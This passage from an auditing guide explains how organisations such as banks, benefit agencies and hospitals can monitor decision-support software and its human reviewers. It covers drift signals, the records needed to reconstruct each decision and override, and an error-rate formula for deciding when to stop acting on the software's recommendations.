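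The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the joint text that replaced the withdrawn American guidance in April 2026, recommends that a bank compare predictions with outcomes, set limits for acceptable performance, and adjust or rebuild any model that falls outside them, including models it buys. The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI and software that only applies fixed rules, so an auditor should not assume that a bank monitors those systems as closely as the models the guidance covers.

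Defaults take months or years to appear. In the meantime, the bank can watch for sudden changes in the share of applicants refused, the average score or the number of blank fields. If refusals jump from 20% to 27% in the week after a software update, the bank should find out why without waiting to see who defaults. Gan and Gan also recommend regularly testing the software on its own with new cases from current work, which can reveal a failure while the software still appears to be running normally.

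Someone other than the reviewers has to be responsible for this task. In a radiology example, Gaube and colleagues assign it to clinical safety officers and let a clinical lead suspend the AI for the affected types of patients.

### 6. Reconstruct decisions from their records

The auditor should pick ten closed cases, including some refusals that nobody appealed, and ask a colleague who had no part in them to work out who decided what. The colleague will need the following records.

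| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and the input data at the time | Whether a wrong record or a software change caused the error |
| Score, threshold, and the name of the threshold's owner | Whether the case was close, and who chose the cut-off |
| What the reviewer saw, in what order and for how long | Whether she could have found the error |
| Her decision and her reason, including when she agreed | Whether she considered the case herself |
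| Any change to the decision after she made it | Whether her override took effect |
| The result of any appeal, and who decided it | Whether somebody new examined the case |

A current screenshot cannot replace the third record, because the screen may have changed since. For overrides, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people working with AI agents, would keep the original output, the exact change, the reviewer, the reason, the relevant policy and the time. It also separates overrides that refine a decision from those that replace it. An officer who approves an applicant the software refused disagrees with it more fundamentally than one who accepts its approval of a loan but corrects the start date.

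People with good grounds to appeal often don't, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends not just counting appeals but also checking how long they take, how many succeed, whether the same errors recur and whether a different person re-examines the case.

### Results that should stop the process

The organisation should set its limit before it sees the results. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers catch a share s of those errors and they wrongly overturn a share f of right recommendations, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

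e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose a bank will accept wrong final decisions in at most 4% of cases. Its software is wrong in 5% of cases, and its officers overturn 1% of correct recommendations and catch half of the seeded errors. The estimated final error rate is then 3.45%. With 100 seeded errors, the uncertainty in s, the share caught, gives a range of about 3.0% to 4.0%, just within the limit. With only 20, the range is 2.4% to 4.6%, and the bank needs more testing before it can claim to meet the limit. If officers miss real errors more often than seeded ones, as the airport results suggest they might, the true rate could exceed 4% even with the first result.

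Now suppose the model deteriorates until it is wrong in 12% of cases. The same officers would leave between 5.7% and 8.1% of decisions wrong, so the bank would exceed its limit even on the most favourable estimate. It should stop acting on the recommendations until it has fixed the model or the review.

Some findings should halt adverse decisions without any calculation, including overrides that have no effect, reviewers who cannot see the evidence they are supposed to check, a seeded case that has affected a real person, and an unlawful rule. A benefit agency in that position should stop issuing and collecting debts. An emergency department cannot stop triage, so it would return to nurses' own ratings if its tests on hidden cases show that nurses can still rate patients safely. If the software is better than nurses alone, restricting it to the patients it handles well may do less harm than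 switching it off.

Stopping protects only future applicants and patients, so the organisation also has to reopen the adverse decisions it has made since the last test it passed. It can identify them from the model versions and dates in its records.
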